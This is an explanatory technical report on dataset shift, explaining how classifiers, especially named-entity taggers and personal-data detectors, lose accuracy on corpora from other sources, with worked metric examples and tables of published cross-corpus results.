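# Large accuracy losses when trained classifiers meet similar data from another source

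## What dataset shift is and how a loss of accuracy is measured

A supervised classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Examples include spam filters, programs that look for disease in X-ray images, and taggers that mark the names of people and places in a text. To measure how well a classifier works, developers set some of the labelled examples aside before training, run the trained classifier on them, and count how often its answers match the labels. A classifier that does well on these held-out examples can do far worse on similar data from other collectors, another place or a later year. Name taggers, for instance, often lose accuracy on a corpus other than the one they learned from.

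A classifier's *source data* are the dataset it was trained on and held-out examples from the same collection. *Target data* are data for the same task, from another source, that the classifier is later used on. Statisticians describe each collection by a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting an input x together with a label y. *Dataset shift* is any difference between the source and target joint distributions. The term goes back to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, 2009). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues surveyed the field in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). They found the same phenomenon under names such as "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fractures between data", and found that some authors used one name for different things.

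### What a held-out score estimates

A classifier's true error rate is an average over all possible inputs, weighted by their probability. A held-out test estimates that average from a sample. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 held-out examples correctly, its estimated accuracy is 90%, or a 10% error rate, with a standard error of just under one percentage point. The standard error reflects only random variation in sampling from the source distribution. A larger held-out set reduces it but adds no information about a different distribution.

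In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) trained a classifier on ordinary images of handwritten digits and tested it on versions that they dimmed more and more strongly away from the centre. The held-out error stayed the same because it was measured on undimmed images, while the actual error rose with the dimming.

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a less artificial case, involving a start-up company that some of the chapter's authors once advised. The company was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without using any sign of the disease. Its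 accuracy would have been just as high on held-out samples from the same two groups, even if it could not tell sick older men from healthy ones. The chapter reports no measurements, so the case is anecdotal, but it clearly illustrates a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the source data but not reliably in the target data.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

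p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the factorisation p(x)p(y|x), p(x) is the frequency of each input and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. In the factorisation p(y)p(x|y), p(y) is the frequency of each class and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a class. The usual name for a shift depends on which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The textbook chapter's example is a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the correct labels have not changed, but the training photographs contained little or no information about what cartoon cats look like. Even a classifier that had learned p(y|x) perfectly could be less accurate after a covariate shift if ambiguous inputs became more common.

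In *label shift* (also "prior probability shift"), p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter whose training data were half spam, in use on mail of which only 10% is spam. Consider a message whose wording is equally common in spam and in ordinary mail. In the training data it has a 50% chance of being spam. In the real inbox, where ordinary messages outnumber spam nine to one, the chance is 10%. Spam looks exactly as it did before, yet a filter that still reports 50% will raise too many false alarms. (The probability p(y|x) therefore does change under label shift, but only because the class frequencies do, and anyone who knows the new frequencies can correct for it.)

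*Concept shift* means that the same input receives a different label. In the textbook chapter's examples, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, and psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis. In labelled datasets, the most common form is perhaps two teams of annotators following different rules. Moreno-Torres and colleagues regard concept shift as the hardest of these problems, and one reason is that it can leave the inputs unchanged. In Steinhardt and Liang's example, a classifier learns to recognise the digits 0 and 1, and the definitions of 0 and 1 are then swapped. Every answer is now wrong, but no amount of unlabelled target data would reveal this because the images look the same as before.

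The relationship between inputs and labels can also change without anyone redefining the labels. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes many changes in p(y|x) in tabular data to missing variables. Two people with identical entries in a census table may differ in something the table omits, such as whether they live near a large employer. If that factor varies between regions, the same entries go with different outcomes in different regions. The paper contrasts this with images, where human labels are fairly consistent and the shift is mostly in p(x).

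Moreno-Torres and colleagues used the three names only for shifts in which one factor changes. They considered shifts in which both change at once rarer, and in 2012 thought them impossible to solve. Later work gives less reason to think such shifts are rare. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) assume that real shifts combine changes in p(x) and p(y|x), and try to measure how much each contributes to a loss of accuracy. In their running example, a classifier trained on data from West Virginia predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

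Several things could have gone wrong. Maryland may simply have more of the people whom the classifier already found difficult in West Virginia. People of the same description may have jobs at different rates in the two states. Or Maryland may have groups that are nearly absent from West Virginia. To separate these, Cai and colleagues construct a shared population, in which each description x has a weight proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are its frequencies in source and target. The weight is small wherever either state has few such people. Write R_p(x) and R_q(x) for the classifier's average error on people of description x in each state, and E_p, E_q and E_s for averages over the source, target and shared populations. The increase in error is then

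E_q[R_q] − E_p[R_p] = (E_s[R_p] − E_p[R_p]) + E_s[R_q − R_p] + (E_q[R_q] − E_s[R_q])

and the terms correspond, in order, to the explanations just given. They also call for different remedies. Reweighting the West Virginia data may help with people who are familiar but difficult, whereas a change in p(y|x) may require new labels from Maryland or additional variables. The method needs some labelled target data, and Cai and colleagues concede that the line between "familiar but difficult" and "unfamiliar" is somewhat arbitrary. It also works on averages. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) objects that earlier methods of this kind were not built to find a subgroup that suffers disproportionately, which a modest average loss can hide.

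### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

*Accuracy* is the share of cases that a classifier labels correctly. It is easy to understand but can mislead when one class is rare. For example, if few words in a text belong to names, a tagger that labels no words as names still has high accuracy.

For such tasks researchers generally prefer *F1*, which combines precision (the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds) in a harmonic mean:

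F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A tagger with perfect precision that finds only 10% of the names has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.55.

Many classifiers give each case a score and label it positive if the score exceeds a threshold. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without relying on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

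The choice of measure can determine whether there appears to be a loss. For example, a detector with 90% sensitivity (recall) and 90% specificity (the share of negative cases it correctly rejects) might be tested on two sets of 10,000 cases, one in which half are positive and another in which 1% are.

| | 5,000 positive cases | 100 positive cases |
|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 4,500 | 90 |
| True cases missed | 500 | 10 |
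| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Precision | 90% | 8.3% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of always answering "negative" | 50% | 99% |

The detector's error rate on each class is unchanged. F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.15 because there are now far more negatives, and the detector still wrongly flags 10% of them. Accuracy stays the same, but this is not reassuring, because a program that always answers "negative" is more accurate in the second setting. AUC would also stay the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues name analysis of the receiver operating characteristic curve as the best-known approach meant to be unaffected by class balance, but note that its use has been controversial.

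AUC can also be misleading because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. If every score at a new site is lower by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold misses cases that it used to catch. The fall in F1 is still a real problem for someone who must check 1,080 alarms to find 90 true cases. But it results from the rarity of true cases and doesn't show whether the detector has become worse at recognising them.

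### A yardstick for collapse

Raw differences in score are hard to compare across tasks. A fall of 20 points means one thing for a classifier with two equally common classes, where guessing gives 50%, and another where there are a hundred classes and guessing gives 1%. The yardstick used from here on is therefore the share of above-baseline performance that disappears:

relative loss = (source score − target score) / (source score − trivial baseline)

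The trivial baseline is the score of a method that ignores the input. For accuracy it is the share of the most common class, for AUC it is 0.5, and for F1 in name tagging it is effectively zero, the score of a tagger that finds nothing. This report uses *collapse* to mean a relative loss of more than half, which is not a standard threshold in the literature.

Suppose a binary classifier with balanced classes falls from 95% accuracy to 72.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so the classifier has lost 22.5 of its 45 points above that baseline. This is a relative loss of 50%, exactly at the threshold. With ten equally common classes, the baseline is 10% and the same fall is a relative loss of only 26%. A relative loss above 100% means that the classifier does worse on the target data than the trivial method did on the source data.

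The relative loss is meaningful only if the baseline is right. In the employment example, the fall from 70% to 61% would be a relative loss of 45% if exactly half the people in the source data had jobs, but 90% if the larger group made up 60% of them. Changes in class balance also distort the measured loss. The detector in the table loses 83% of its F1, measured from zero, which would count as a collapse even though its behaviour on each class is unchanged. When class frequencies differ between source and target, AUC or separate error rates for each class are safer measures.

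### Harder data or failed transfer

Target data can also be harder for any classifier, because the photographs are blurrier, the classes resemble one another more closely, or the labels contain more mistakes. Even a classifier trained on the target data would then score lower, so the change of source would not explain the whole loss.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, set out the difficulty in a thought experiment. A model trained on dataset A scores 90 on held-out data from A and 75 on both B and C. In each case the "source drop" is 15 points. Now suppose that a model trained and tested on B would score 80, and one trained and tested on C would score 70. The "target drop", measured from these scores, is 5 points for B. For C it is minus 5, since the model from A does better there than one trained on C itself. The two drops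 differ by exactly the gap between the home scores:

source drop = target drop + (source home score − target home score)

For B that is 15 = 5 + 10, and for C it is 15 = −5 + 20.

A fair test of transfer therefore needs a second classifier, trained on the target data and preferably on a similar number of examples. Often there are too few labelled target examples for this, which is usually why a classifier trained on other data was used. Training on a mixture of source and target data is an alternative that needs fewer labelled target examples. Human performance is another possible reference. If people do as well on the target data as on the source data, greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the classifier's loss of accuracy, at least where people and classifiers find the same things difficult.

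Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 shifts, using 21 language models and seven tasks. They conclude that a large source drop often reflects harder target data, and that tests on deliberately difficult examples make models look less robust than they are. The average loss was small for most of their tasks. RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters that they trained further on each task, lost 0.3 points when answering questions about Wikipedia articles on unfamiliar topics and 3 points when judging the sentiment of reviews.

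In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model has to identify the particular features that a review praises or criticises. RoBERTa-large's average F1 on this task fell from 73.3 on data from the source it was trained on (its home score) to 49.4 on data from other sources, a relative loss of about a third. Harder data cannot account for this average loss, because every dataset served as both source and target, so the differences in difficulty cancel out. Among models trained in this way, the gap between home scores explained only 27% of the variation in source drops for aspect-based sentiment analysis, compared with 96% for question generation, which had almost no average loss.

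A model with a small loss can still perform poorly. On a subset of the same aspect data, GPT-4 with four worked examples in its prompt fell from 51.0 to 47.9 when the examples came from another dataset, a relative loss of 6%. The best model with task-specific training fell from 74.4 to 47.2, a relative loss of 37%, so the two were practically level on the target data.

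## Named-entity taggers run on corpora they were not trained on

Named-entity recognition (NER) means finding the names in a text and sorting them into types, usually person, organisation and location. The best programs of the 1990s were nearly as good as human annotators at doing this on newspaper articles. The same programs did much worse on e-mail, and later ones did poorly even on business reports that resembled news.

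### How a tagger's output becomes an F1 score

A tagger gives every word a label. In the usual scheme, B-PER marks the first word of a person's name, I-PER marks any further word of it, and O marks a word outside all names. The labels yield a list of spans, each with a start, an end and a type, and exact matching counts a span as correct only if all three are right. Suppose a tagger is given the sentence "Maria Lopez left Acme Corporation for Leeds" and returns "Maria Lopez" as a person and "Acme" and "Leeds" as organisations. Only "Maria Lopez" is correct, because "Acme" has the wrong end and "Leeds" has the wrong type. Each of these errors counts as both a false positive and a miss, so precision, recall and F1 are all one third.

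The scoring program of the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a series of public evaluations in the 1990s, was more lenient and gave partial credit for an answer with the right type but the wrong extent, or the reverse. If each near miss earns half a point, the same output scores two thirds. A fall in F1 therefore means little unless the same scoring rule produced both figures.

Most studies also compute F1 over all the names in a corpus together, which gives the most common type of name the most weight. A tagger that is weak on organisations will have a lower F1 on a corpus with a larger share of organisations, even if it tags each type as well as before.

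### E-mail and telephone calls

Kosseim and Poibeau had each written a tagger for news, Exibum and Lexis, and found that it failed on informal text (*Extraction de noms propres à partir de textes variés*, 2001). Both taggers used hand-written rules and dictionaries designed for news articles, which took the place of training. To check whether the problem was specific to their own programs, they also tested Alembic and TextPro, two publicly available systems that ranked among the best at the MUC evaluations. The two new corpora were manual transcripts of telephone calls from the search-and-rescue division of the Canadian armed forces and e-mails about telecommunications. The table gives combined precision and recall for names of people, places and organisations.

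| | New corpus | Score on news (MUC-6) | Score on new corpus | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextPro | Telephone calls | 0.86 | 0.41 | 52% |
| Lexis | E-mail | 0.90 | 0.50 | 44% |
| Alembic | Telephone calls | 0.86 | 0.50 to 0.57 | 34% to 42% |
| Exibum | Telephone calls | 0.69 | 0.44 | 36% |
| People | Telephone calls | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0% |
| People | E-mail | 0.97 | 0.90 | 7% |

Of the losses in the table, only TextPro's counts as a collapse, and only just. Alembic did so badly on the e-mails that the MUC scoring tools could not process its output. In an informal check, Alembic scored below 0.30, a loss of at least 65%.

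The transcripts contain only 2,200 words, so repeated errors on a few words can noticeably change a score. Alembic mislabelled two frequent words throughout, and it scores 0.50 with those words included and 0.57 without them. People did as well on the telephone calls as on the news (although their news score also covers dates and amounts of money), so harder text is unlikely to explain the programs' losses on the calls.

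Most of the misses occurred because the text lacked cues that the rules relied on. Newspapers write "Mr" before a surname and "Inc." after a company name, but people on the telephone rarely use either. The rescue staff also often shortened "Transportation Safety Board" to "Transportation Safety", dropping the one word that marks it as an organisation.

Kosseim and Poibeau then improved Lexis by enlarging its dictionaries and adding a way to reuse names it had already recognised. Once a rule had recognised "Mr Kassianov", the program also tagged "Kassianov" alone. These changes raised the e-mail score to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding a rule that an unknown word between two people's names in a list is probably also a person's name raised it to 0.84. The developers designed these changes after studying the errors in the e-mails and tested them on the same corpus, so 0.84 shows what adaptation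 can achieve but probably overestimates how well Lexis would do on other people's e-mail.

### Company filings and business news

Vilain, Su and Lubar (2007), in *Entity Extraction is a Boring Solved Problem*, chose texts much closer to news than informal speech or e-mail, and expected good transfer. Their largest set consisted of annual reports for 2003 that eight Fortune 500 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, each 22 to 54 pages long. Their own tagger did badly on these reports. They suspected that the length and accounting jargon were the cause, so they collected forty web stories about the same companies from outlets such as CNN Money and Motley Fool. For comparison, they added ten current-events stories from the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* websites, chosen to resemble the MUC data.

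The researchers ran five taggers. Licences prevented them from naming most of these, so they used the names of Disney heroines. Pocahontas and Belle were rule-based. Jasmine and Mulan were open-source statistical taggers trained on the MUC-6 corpus. Jasmine used a hidden Markov model and Mulan a conditional random field, and both choose the most probable sequence of labels for a sentence. Ariel was the researchers' own rule-based system and the only one previously tuned to SEC filings. The researchers wrote answer keys following the MUC-6 rules, converted each tagger's output to the same categories, and scored it with the MUC scorer, which gives partial credit. The F1 scores below are out of 100 and combine people, organisations and locations.

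| | Pocahontas | Belle | Jasmine | Mulan | Ariel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC-like news | 94.3 | 68.5 | 74.5 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Business news | 80.1 | 73.5 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 72.3 |
| SEC filings | 61.1 | 36.4 | 42.7 | 52.6 | 74.5 |
| SEC filings, "the Corporation" optional | 68.0 | 42.8 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 74.7 |
| Relative loss, news to filings | 35% | 47% | 43% | 38% | 18% |

None of the pooled losses is a collapse, though Belle's comes close. Pocahontas and Mulan each lost more than 32 points, and it made little difference that one used hand-written rules and the other learned from labelled examples. Belle's score for organisations alone did collapse, from an F1 of 58 on the MUC-like news to 10 on the filings, a relative loss of 83%. Its organisation score on the business stories was 72, so it was not generally bad at tagging companies.

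The news scores are based on only ten stories, which are later articles similar to those in MUC-6 rather than held-out MUC-6 articles. No tagger in the study was trained on filings alone, so it is unclear how much of the loss a system trained that way would also have shown. Ariel's scores provide limited evidence. With tuning, it scored 74.5 on the filings, which was higher than its 72.3 on business news but well below its 90.4 on current events.

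Vilain and colleagues traced the errors to several habits of business writing. For example, a newspaper shortens "3M Corporation" to "3M", whereas a filing shortens it to "the Corporation". The answer key counted both as names, but only Ariel had rules for the second. When the researchers made those mentions optional in scoring, the other four taggers recovered 3.5 to 6.9 points, roughly a tenth to a fifth of what they had lost.

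The corpora differ in their mix of names. Organisations made up 29% of the names in the MUC-like stories, 65% in the business stories and 70% in the filings, and most of the taggers found organisations harder than people or places. The published scores for each name type allow a rough estimate of the effect. If Pocahontas had kept its news score on every type and only the mix had changed to that of the filings, its average would have fallen by 3 or 4 points. It actually fell by 33. The same calculation gives a fall of under 2 points for Mulan. For Belle it gives about 12 of the 32 points lost, because Belle's news score was already much lower on organisations than on the other types. This change in mix, known as label shift, therefore explains a fair part of Belle's loss but very little of the loss for Pocahontas and Mulan, which had the highest news scores if Ariel's tuning is set aside.

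The organisations were also of a different kind. Current-events stories mention bodies such as Congress and Hamas, which a developer can put in a list. Business texts mention companies and their divisions, which are too numerous to list, so a tagger has to rely on the form of the name. The most useful part of that form is the company's designator, such as "Inc." Traditional newspapers generally give it at least once in a story, but the business stories from web publishers often never did. The researchers traced how Ariel's rules had produced its mistakes and found that a missing designator was implicated in 81% of the organisation names it failed to find. The designator alone might not have been enough to identify all of these names, but the figure shows how much the program depended on a detail of house style.

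Document length lowered accuracy more indirectly. Many taggers make two passes over a document, first tagging the names they identify with high confidence, then tagging every other mention that matches. Lexis's method for "Kassianov" is a version of this. It mostly helps in a short article, but in a 50-page report an early error can spread to every later repetition of the name, and there are more chances to make one. The filings are also full of words that merely look like organisation names. "AMD Athlon" is a product, which the MUC rules excluded, while "Health Care" may be an operating division in one sentence and a market in the next.

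### Biomedical names and the trouble with comparing corpora

Taggers of the 2020s learn from far more text and depend less on surface cues such as "Inc.", yet their accuracy still differs widely between corpora. Sänger, Garda and colleagues (2024), in *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition*, surveyed 28 tools that extract names of genes, diseases, chemicals and species from scientific text. They tested five, including their own HunFlair2, on three corpora that none of the five had been trained on, according to the tools' documentation. Each tool had to find a name and link it to the right entry in a reference database, so that "tumor protein p53" and "TP53" led to the same gene. HunFlair2 had the best average F1, 58.8, followed by PubTator with 54.3, and the weakest tool averaged 24.4.

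For two of the tools the researchers set these results beside scores that the developers had published for familiar corpora.

| | Published, familiar corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| PubTator, chemicals | 77.2 | 31.3 |
| PubTator, diseases | 80.7 | 40.8 |
| PubTator, genes | 72.7 | 85.9 |
| BERN2, chemicals | 96.6 | 41.7 |
| BERN2, diseases | 93.9 | 47.3 |
| BERN2, genes | 95.9 | 43.8 |

PubTator's 59% loss on chemicals would count as a collapse by the yardstick, as would BERN2's losses on chemicals and genes. But Sänger and colleagues warn that the two columns are not directly comparable. The published figures cover only the linking step, and BERN2's are accuracies, while the new figures also measure whether a tool finds the name. Each loss therefore reflects both a change of corpus and a harder task, and the table does not separate their effects.

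PubTator's score for genes was higher on the new corpus than the published score, because the new corpus was easier for this task. Many species have a gene of the same name, and a tool must work out which one a sentence refers to. The higher share of human genes in the new corpus, about 96% compared with 48% in the corpus behind the published score, removes most of this ambiguity. A comparison that used only genes would have suggested that PubTator improves on corpora from other sources.

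Some of the lowest scores reflected differences in convention. BERN2's F1 for species was 14.4. Mice account for half of the species mentions in that corpus, and the answer key links them to the database entry for the house mouse, while BERN2 linked them to an entry for an unspecified mouse. Conventions for where a name begins and ends also differed. In a separate test of finding names without linking them, BERN2's F1 for genes was 48 when boundaries had to match to within one character, and 40.7 points higher when an overlapping span was enough. BERN2 often tagged "AKT-1 gene" where the key had only "AKT-1".

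Teams of annotators follow different conventions, a form of concept shift that has no neutral solution. In "breast and ovarian cancer", some teams mark "breast" and "ovarian cancer", others mark the whole phrase as one mention with two identifiers, and others mark "breast cancer" as a name with a gap in the middle. A tagger trained on one convention will lose points when scored against another. Sänger and colleagues conclude that the losses are large, but that their results cannot be used to predict the loss in a given application. They see no reliable substitute for labelling some of the application's own text to measure it.

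### Large language models and annotation rules

Large language models fine-tuned on labelled examples of named-entity tagging roughly match older taggers on corpora they were trained on. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open models with three to nine billion parameters to rewrite sentences with the names in labelled brackets. The best, LLaMA 3.1 8B, reached an F1 of 93.9 on CoNLL-2003, a news corpus that many taggers are trained on. The best older tagger reached 93.6, and BERT-MRC, which uses an older and much smaller language model, reached 93.0. On three other corpora, the best older tagger beat all eight models, by about four points on biomedical text.

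These scores are for held-out sentences from the training corpus, and the MUC systems also scored in the nineties on their own corpora. The types of error are a better guide to how the models might perform on other corpora. BERT-MRC missed the name entirely in 45.5% of its errors, but LLaMA did so in only 13.7%. In another 38.2% of LLaMA's errors, it marked the right words as a name but gave them the wrong type. For example, it labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" a location, but the CoNLL rules class adjectives derived from names as "miscellaneous". Zhan and colleagues attribute such errors to a conflict between the model's general knowledge and the dataset's rules. This seems plausible, but they give only examples and do not test it directly.

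If they are right, a better language model may recognise unfamiliar names and still lose F1 where the annotators defined entity types differently. This is a separate question from how much familiar names contribute to a tagger's score, and from how well CoNLL taggers perform on a test set of news from 2020.

### Redaction of personal data

Tests on unseen corpora are easier to find for the detection of personally identifiable information (PII), a task closely related to NER. Redaction programs mask names, addresses, telephone numbers and other personal details before someone shares a text. Missing one can expose a person, so recall matters more here than in most uses of a tagger.

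Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *PRvL*, compared four models at finding personal data in English text. Three were trained on English texts from AI4Privacy-300K, a synthetic dataset. BERT-NER, a conventional tagger, labels each word, while LLaMA 3.1 8B and a model that the paper calls DeepSeek-Q1 learned to write out the sentence with masks in place of the personal data. The fourth, GPT-4, was not trained on these texts but received similar worked examples with each sentence. The researchers then ran all four on English text from a later and more varied AI4Privacy collection that had supplied neither training data nor worked examples. The F1 scores below were calculated from the paper's precision and recall for finding the right span regardless of its type.

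| | F1, source | F1, external English | Relative loss | Recall, source | Recall, external English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-NER | 0.94 | 0.70 | 26% | 98% | 74% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.76 | 22% | 96% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-Q1 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 21% | 98% | 69% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.89 | 0.84 | 6% | 90% | 78% |

These losses are moderate by the yardstick, but they are severe for someone whose address is in the text. DeepSeek-Q1 missed about 2% of the personal data in the source set and 31% in the external set. GPT-4 was the worst of the four models on the source data and the best on the external data. Calderon and colleagues found that a prompted GPT-4 was similarly steady in aspect-based sentiment analysis.

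Garza and colleagues conclude that language models generalise well in redaction, and their Spanish and Italian results support this. DeepSeek-Q1, with no training on either language, had an F1 of 0.93 in Spanish and 0.99 in Italian. But the Spanish and Italian examples were either translations or synthetic texts built from English templates, so the sentence structure may have stayed familiar while the words changed. That would explain why the models did better in a new language than on new English. BERT-NER's F1, however, fell from 0.94 to 0.45 in Italian. It still found 92% of the personal data there, but only 30% of what it masked was personal.

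The external English set comes from the same family of synthetic data as the source, so real documents might differ more. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that synthetic text can give over-optimistic estimates and limited transfer when it lacks the errors and ambiguities of real writing. However, *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) describes a detector trained entirely on synthetic text that had the highest F1 of the models compared on two sets of real legal and medical documents. It tended to mistake common nouns, organisations and products for personal names. This result shows that the training transferred to some extent, but the loss cannot be calculated without a score on the detector's own synthetic data.

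Annotation rules also cause trouble here. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, found that public datasets disagree about what counts as a detection even after their categories are mapped to a common list. They relabelled 1.12 million examples from 77 datasets under one definition and trained a small detector on the result. At a setting with few false alarms, it had higher recall than the larger models in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and 9 of 14 under the original ones, so its ranking depended partly on which labels were used for scoring.

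Also, no one type of program probably transfers best everywhere. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested rule-based detectors, encoders (models that label each word, as BERT-NER does) and large language models under seven kinds of natural shift, and found that they failed in different ways. It recommends combining them.

### Adaptation with target examples

Much recent work on "cross-domain NER" trains a model on a large source corpus and then on a small number of labelled target examples before testing it. A good score shows that the model can adapt from a few labelled examples, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would perform on a new corpus without any.

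Wang, Wu and Jin (2026), in *Mitigating Entity Type Confusion in Cross-Domain NER*, used nearly 15,000 CoNLL-2003 examples as source data. Their target was CrossNER, which covers five subject areas with only 100 or 200 training examples in each. They scored their base model, the fairly small language model Flan-T5-base, first on just finding names and then on both finding them and giving the right type.

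| Target area | Types | Target examples | F1, finding only | F1, finding and typing | The same, with added reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 9 | 200 | 87.2 | 70.3 | 83.5 |
| Science | 17 | 200 | 82.1 | 70.0 | 81.4 |
| Music | 13 | 100 | 85.6 | 75.3 | 83.7 |
| Literature | 12 | 100 | 83.8 | 67.9 | 79.0 |
| AI | 14 | 100 | 81.4 | 63.6 | 74.3 |

After a little training on the target corpora, the model found most of the names but often gave them the wrong type. The source corpus has four broad types, while the target corpora distinguish scientists from politicians and albums from songs. In a sentence that lists *Reign in Blood* among other thrash-metal records, the model labeled the albums as songs, and the sentence contained little to show that they were albums.

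Wang and colleagues identified the types the model was most likely to confuse, partly from its errors on labelled target data. They had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, explain why each name belonged to its type and not to the one it was most likely to be confused with, and trained Flan-T5 to use these explanations. Average F1 for finding and typing names rose from 69.4 to 80.4, while F1 for finding them alone rose by about 3 points. Most of the gain therefore came from better typing, and part of it came from what GPT-4o-mini already knew about the albums and politicians named.

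The drop from scores in the nineties on CoNLL-2003 to the sixties and seventies on CrossNER is not a relative loss in the sense used for the filings or the e-mails, because CrossNER has two to four times as many entity types. A tagger trained only on CoNLL could not be evaluated on the same task, because it lacks some of the labels. For an album, its closest label is "miscellaneous".

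## How far familiar names explain the losses in entity recognition

A tagger can score well on held-out text simply because most of the names in it also appeared in the training data. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020) report in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* that 52% of the name mentions in the CoNLL-2003 test set also occur in the training set with the same type. The share is 67% in OntoNotes, a larger corpus that covers several genres. A corpus from another source usually has fewer familiar names, so the tagger's score might fall for that reason alone. If so, its accuracy within each group, familiar and unfamiliar names, would stay the same, and only the proportions of the two groups would change. The experiments support only part of this explanation.

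### A newswire tagger on other corpora

Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, ran three taggers on seven English corpora: MUC-7, CoNLL-2003, ACE, OntoNotes and three collections of tweets (MSM 2013, Ritter and UMBC). ACE and OntoNotes each contain several genres, such as newswire, broadcast news and telephone conversations, so there were 19 test sets in total. Two of the taggers, Stanford NER and CRFSuite, are conditional random fields. Stanford NER's features had been tuned on CoNLL news, while CRFSuite used only features extracted from the training text. The third, SENNA, is a neural network whose word representations come from large amounts of unlabelled text. The researchers reduced the entity types in every corpus to person, location and organisation.

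Each tagger was first trained and tested within the same corpus. The taggers were then trained on OntoNotes newswire, the largest set, and tested on the other 18. A name counted as seen if it occurred anywhere in the training data, whatever its label. The table gives average F1 over the three taggers.

| | Seen names | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same corpus | 76.74 | 53.76 |
| Trained on OntoNotes newswire | 56.10 | 47.73 |

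Unseen names were harder in both settings, but the change of corpus lowered scores more on seen names, by 21 points compared with 6 on unseen ones. The same-corpus averages are only approximate, because the paper's detailed table gives 79.55 for seen names and repeats several of Stanford NER's scores for seen names as SENNA's scores for unseen names. CRFSuite's scores do not have this copying error and show the pattern even more clearly. Its F1 fell from 75.0 to 51.5 on seen names but only from 45.6 to 45.2 on unseen ones.

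Performance on unseen names probably held up partly because the training set was large. OntoNotes newswire has 33,676 training names, compared with 321 in UMBC. On six of the 18 test sets, Stanford NER did better after training on newswire than after training on the target corpus, and five of those six corpora had fewer than 1,000 training names.

Stanford NER, trained on OntoNotes newswire, scored 82.8 on held-out text from that source and less than half of that on eight of the 18 test sets, a loss this report counts as a collapse. But it also did poorly on most of those eight when trained on them, so harder text or too few training examples must account for much of the loss. ACE broadcast news was the only test set where the newswire tagger scored less than half as much as a tagger trained on the target corpus.

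Its F1 there was 0, as was CRFSuite's, and SENNA's was 10.4. The corpus is a transcript with all names in lower case, while names in OntoNotes newswire begin with capitals. Training on the corpus's own examples gave F1 scores of 32 to 51, so the text could be tagged to some extent. The newswire taggers had evidently learned to depend on the capital letters that mark names in edited news.

### A tagger that only remembers

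Augenstein and colleagues built a tagger that only memorizes names, to measure how well memorization alone could perform. It stores every name in the training data with its most frequent label. In new text, it marks each stored name it finds, preferring the longest match, and ignores everything else.

Suppose the training data contain "Jordan" three times as a person and once as a location, "New York" twice as a location, and "New York Times" once as an organisation. The test text has five names: Jordan the country, Jordan the basketball player, the New York Times, Leeds and Maria Lopez. The memoriser labels both Jordans as people, labels the New York Times correctly because it uses the longer match, and misses Leeds and Maria Lopez. Two of its three labels are correct, and they cover two of the five names, so precision is 67%, recall 40% and F1 0.50. On another text with five names, where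 only New York occurs in the training data, its F1 would be 0.33.

Augenstein and colleagues conclude that the memoriser's score consistently predicts how well real taggers do, both within and across corpora. For checking this conclusion, the table gives their published F1 scores for Stanford NER and the memoriser on some of the test sets, with each trained either on the test set's own corpus or on OntoNotes newswire.

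| Test set | Stanford NER, same corpus | Stanford NER, newswire | Memoriser, same corpus | Memoriser, newswire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (test B) | 87.1 | 53.5 | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| OntoNotes broadcast conversation | 72.5 | 69.4 | 20.2 | 28.2 |
| OntoNotes broadcast news | 85.8 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 30.6 |
| ACE broadcast news | 41.6 | 0 | 25.9 | 0.3 |
| ACE telephone speech | 53.4 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 37.2 |
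| MSM tweets | 70.3 | 38.9 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| UMBC tweets | 23.9 | 37.6 | 9.9 | 19.7 |

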